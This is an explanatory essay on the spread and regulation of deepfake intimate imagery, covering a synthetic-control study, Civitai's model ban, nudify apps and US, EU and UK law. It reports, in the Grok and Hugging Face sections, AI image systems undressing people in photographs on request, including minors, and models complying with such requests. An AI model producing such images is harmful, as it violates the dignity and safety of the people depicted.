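On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing NCII, including synthetic images. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. MrDeepFakes shut down a week after the vote. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) examined whether activity on other sites fell after these two events. They counted posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on the forum 4chan and on two pornographic sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

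Comparing posts before and after the events would not be enough, because a whole site can grow or shrink for unrelated reasons. The study therefore used a synthetic control, an estimate of how many deepfake posts each site would have had without the two events. It builds this estimate from the site's other pornographic sections:

ŷ(t) = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + wₙyₙ(t)

Here y₁(t) to yₙ(t) are the numbers of posts in the n comparison sections in week t. The weights w₁ to wₙ are zero or greater and add up to 1. The software chooses them so that the estimate ŷ(t) follows the number of posts in the deepfake section as closely as possible before the House vote. After the vote, the gap between the real number of posts and ŷ(t) is the estimated effect. For example, suppose two comparison sections have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and receive 1,000 and 500 posts in a week. The estimate is 600 + 200 = 800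 posts, so if the deepfake section receives 1,100, the gap is 300.

Such a gap could still be due to chance. To check, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had affected that section. They ranked all the sections by how much worse the estimate fitted after the vote than before it. On Website A, the deepfake section ranked first of 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. On 4chan, there were only ten sections to rank, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

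| Section | Average gap in posts per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 |

Website A's deepfake section also gained about 111 more new contributors each week than expected, counting as new anyone who had not posted in the previous two months. On 4chan, the researchers read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts, and 86.1% asked for synthetic NCII. Some of these users wanted a face swap, which is what ReActor does. Most of the targets were not famous, and the posts often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

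The figures show no overall fall, but they are weaker evidence that the two events caused the increases. Website A's deepfake section began to pull ahead in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Its users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to Britain's 16 March deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, which makes its numbers harder to interpret. Two of Website B's three sections showed no significant change, and its users choose their own tags, so some may simply have relabelled their posts.

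Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mostly moved from one site to another, but their figures suggest that something else also contributed. MrDeepFakes collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that weekly average. Unless MrDeepFakes had become far busier towards the end, its former users can't account for most of the growth. Better image generators might, and a synthetic control can't rule them out, because they would increase deepfake posts without increasing other pornography.

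The study also ended before platforms had to comply with the law's removal rules, which took effect in May 2026. It therefore measured the response to an approaching law and the loss of one website, with little or no enforcement. It found no evidence that any of the three sites was removing material.

Closing a website is only partly comparable to removing code. When MrDeepFakes closed, its users lost finished videos, technical advice and an audience all at once. People who had already installed ReActor lost nothing immediately, so removing code should have a smaller effect at first. That effect may grow over time, because someone has to keep a program working as the software around it changes, while switching to another forum takes minutes and no skill.

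### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a closer comparison because, like GitHub, it removed downloadable tools. It hosted most of the nearly 35,000 models of particular people that *Deepfakes on Demand* counted. Its rules prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site but not models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing harmless example pictures.

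Civitai tightened these rules in stages. In August 2024 it banned bounties (paid requests to other users) for depictions of real people. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found that users kept posting them. They identified 323 deepfake requests among 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Civitai's notice telling users to keep depictions of real people non-sexual appeared on 86% of the deepfake requests classed as safe for work, but on only 58% of the sexual ones.

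In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai extended the ban to models across its site. It deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had organised to save the models, and by July had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

That is about a tenth of the deleted models, though the copying was still under way and other copies may exist elsewhere. The uploaders gave the files generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not bring them up. Determined users could still get many of the models, but someone browsing casually could not easily find them. Nobody seems to have published download figures for the copies, which would show how much this mattered.

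The ban may have done more to prevent new models than to eliminate old ones. In December 2024, users added almost 2,400 models of real people to Civitai. Much of the supply came from a few uploaders, one of whom had posted 975 models. Almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted just one. If Civitai enforces the ban, uploaders lose their largest audience and the tips they could collect on the site.

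### Does convenience matter?

The best argument for removing a tool like ReActor from GitHub is that most people won't go to much trouble to find it elsewhere. Users look for such programs on GitHub, and developers publish updates and answer questions there. A listing also makes a project look respectable. Removal takes all of this away, even if a determined person can still find a copy.

Evidence from commercial "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, supports this argument indirectly. The Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in photographs (cited in Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times. That total includes downloads by people who wanted the apps for something else, but it is far larger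 than any figure for ReActor. After press coverage, both companies removed dozens of the apps.

Some developers then found ways to stay in the app stores, or had already done so. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *A hidden network of nudifying tools was found lurking* that an investigation found hundreds of apps with explicit image generators disguised as harmless tools, such as pet photo editors and language tutors. This shows how easily developers can evade a check of an app's description. It also suggests that they highly value a place in a mainstream app store.

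Developers of open deepfake software tend to doubt that they can influence what happens to their work. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed contributors to one such project. *That's important, but* (2023) summarises their finding that the contributors felt unable to control how others used the software, given the core principle of open source.

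Open-source licences let anyone use the code for any purpose, as Widder explains in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of such licences, accepts that this means "giving evil people freedom, too". The Free Software Foundation, which also promotes free licences, argues that even a ban on using software for torture would be unenforceable. In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*, Widder discusses how open code lets more people inspect a program for faults in how it works, but also makes developers less accountable for what others do with it.

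The safeguards in roop and FaceSwapLab show that developers decide what most users get by default, though the contributors were right that they couldn't stop a determined user. A licence that permits every use doesn't oblige GitHub to host the program. The clearest result of ReActor's removal is that Gourieff's current version now has a filter by default, which users have to go out of their way to avoid.

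The other benefits of removal are plausible but unproven. Researchers have counted forum posts after a closure and models that reappeared after a ban, but no one has published figures on how many people gave up looking for ReActor, failed to install a copy, stopped using an outdated one or came to see the program as disreputable. The claim that removal is futile is no better supported, because it depends on the same missing figures.

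### NCII without a face swapper

While GitHub was dealing with programs like ReActor, it became easier to make NCII without them. In late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children and posted them in replies on X. Ding and colleagues cite a rate of more than 6,700 images an hour. Users needed only a photograph and a short request. They did not have to install a program or find a nude picture to put the face on.

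On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image function to paying subscribers, but people could still use it for free through Grok's website and mobile app. In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

A filter could have worked much better in Grok than in ReActor. Grok runs on xAI's servers, so users can't delete its safeguards, and xAI can change them for everyone at once. The same is true of many Hugging Face Spaces, which are small apps that developers publish and anyone can use in a browser.

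*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European watchdog AI Forensics, found almost no such safeguards in these Spaces. On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any check of the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph. When the researchers then gave the models behind nine top-ranked image editors an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her, seven complied.

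They also published image-editing Spaces to see what people would ask for. These recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week, the Spaces received 1,081 distinct requests, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved someone recognisable.

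These are percentages of requests, not people. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that could identify a user, so they couldn't tell whether one person had sent many requests after seeing the error message. They also didn't know how many of the photographs showed real people. The result is still hard to dismiss, because nothing about the Spaces advertised sexual content.

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools but said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform. In a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published on 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain these limits.

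A week later, AI Forensics offered a partial answer. A host could test each app once to see whether it can make NCII, instead of scanning every picture. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) note in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that flagging explicit output is not enough, because people also make sexual images consensually. Their method therefore checks whether the result still shows the person in the original photograph. According to the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a prototype automatically found Spaces that could produce NCII.

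This is a better test than a nudity detector, but it still can't establish consent, and it works only if the host can run the tool. GitHub mainly stores code that people run elsewhere, so it would have to set up each program before testing it.

### Whom does the law reach?

American law mostly targets the people who make or share NCII, and to some extent the websites that carry it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this. The Act would have made little difference to ReActor's repository, which distributed code, because victims can use it to report images but not the programs that made them.

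State laws are similar. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them, from 44 states, and found only five that explicitly address technology companies or developers. The California and New York laws concern websites that carry the images, and the other three concern the tools. Tennessee makes it an offence to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software "designed for the purpose of creating" prohibited material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Texas punishes the person who makes the deepfake and exempts some developers of publicly available AI software.

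Minnesota added a much broader law in May 2026. Anyone who "owns or controls" a website, program or other service must not let users access, download or use it to "nudify" an image. Unlike Tennessee's test, this one doesn't depend on what the developer built the program for.

The difference matters for dual-use tools. A test based on design would easily cover DeepNude, which did nothing but undress women, but ReActor would be a harder case because it swaps faces of all kinds. A prosecutor would have to show that Gourieff designed it for abuse, perhaps by pointing to the word "uncensored" in the headline. In Minnesota, the case would probably depend on whether putting a face on an already nude body counts as nudifying an image. Arkansas's law seems to fit the original ReActor best, because safeguards are part of its test and Gourieff advertised having none.

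A broad rule like Minnesota's could also put pressure on developers of general image editors, much as iperov feared GitHub's rule would. A test based on a tool's design protects those developers, but it gives makers of nudifying tools a reason to describe them as something more general.

The European Union has tried to combine the two approaches. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe a ban on AI systems that are designed to create NCII or lack reasonable safeguards against it. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved the ban as part of changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December if the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, formally adopted it.

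Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, argues that the ban will miss the point because the tools that undress people don't need to be apps and are already on Hugging Face. That may be too pessimistic, since a Space without safeguards could fall under the second part of the ban. It is less clear whether responsibility would fall on the person who published the Space, the developer of the model or Hugging Face, which runs the Space. With a program like ReActor, regulators would also have to identify a developer who uses a pseudonym and earns little or nothing from which to pay a fine.

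The United Kingdom first prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes, through its Online Safety Act, and critics objected that making them remained legal. The government later signalled that it would criminalise making them too. By July 2026 it had also taken steps to ban nudification apps, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.
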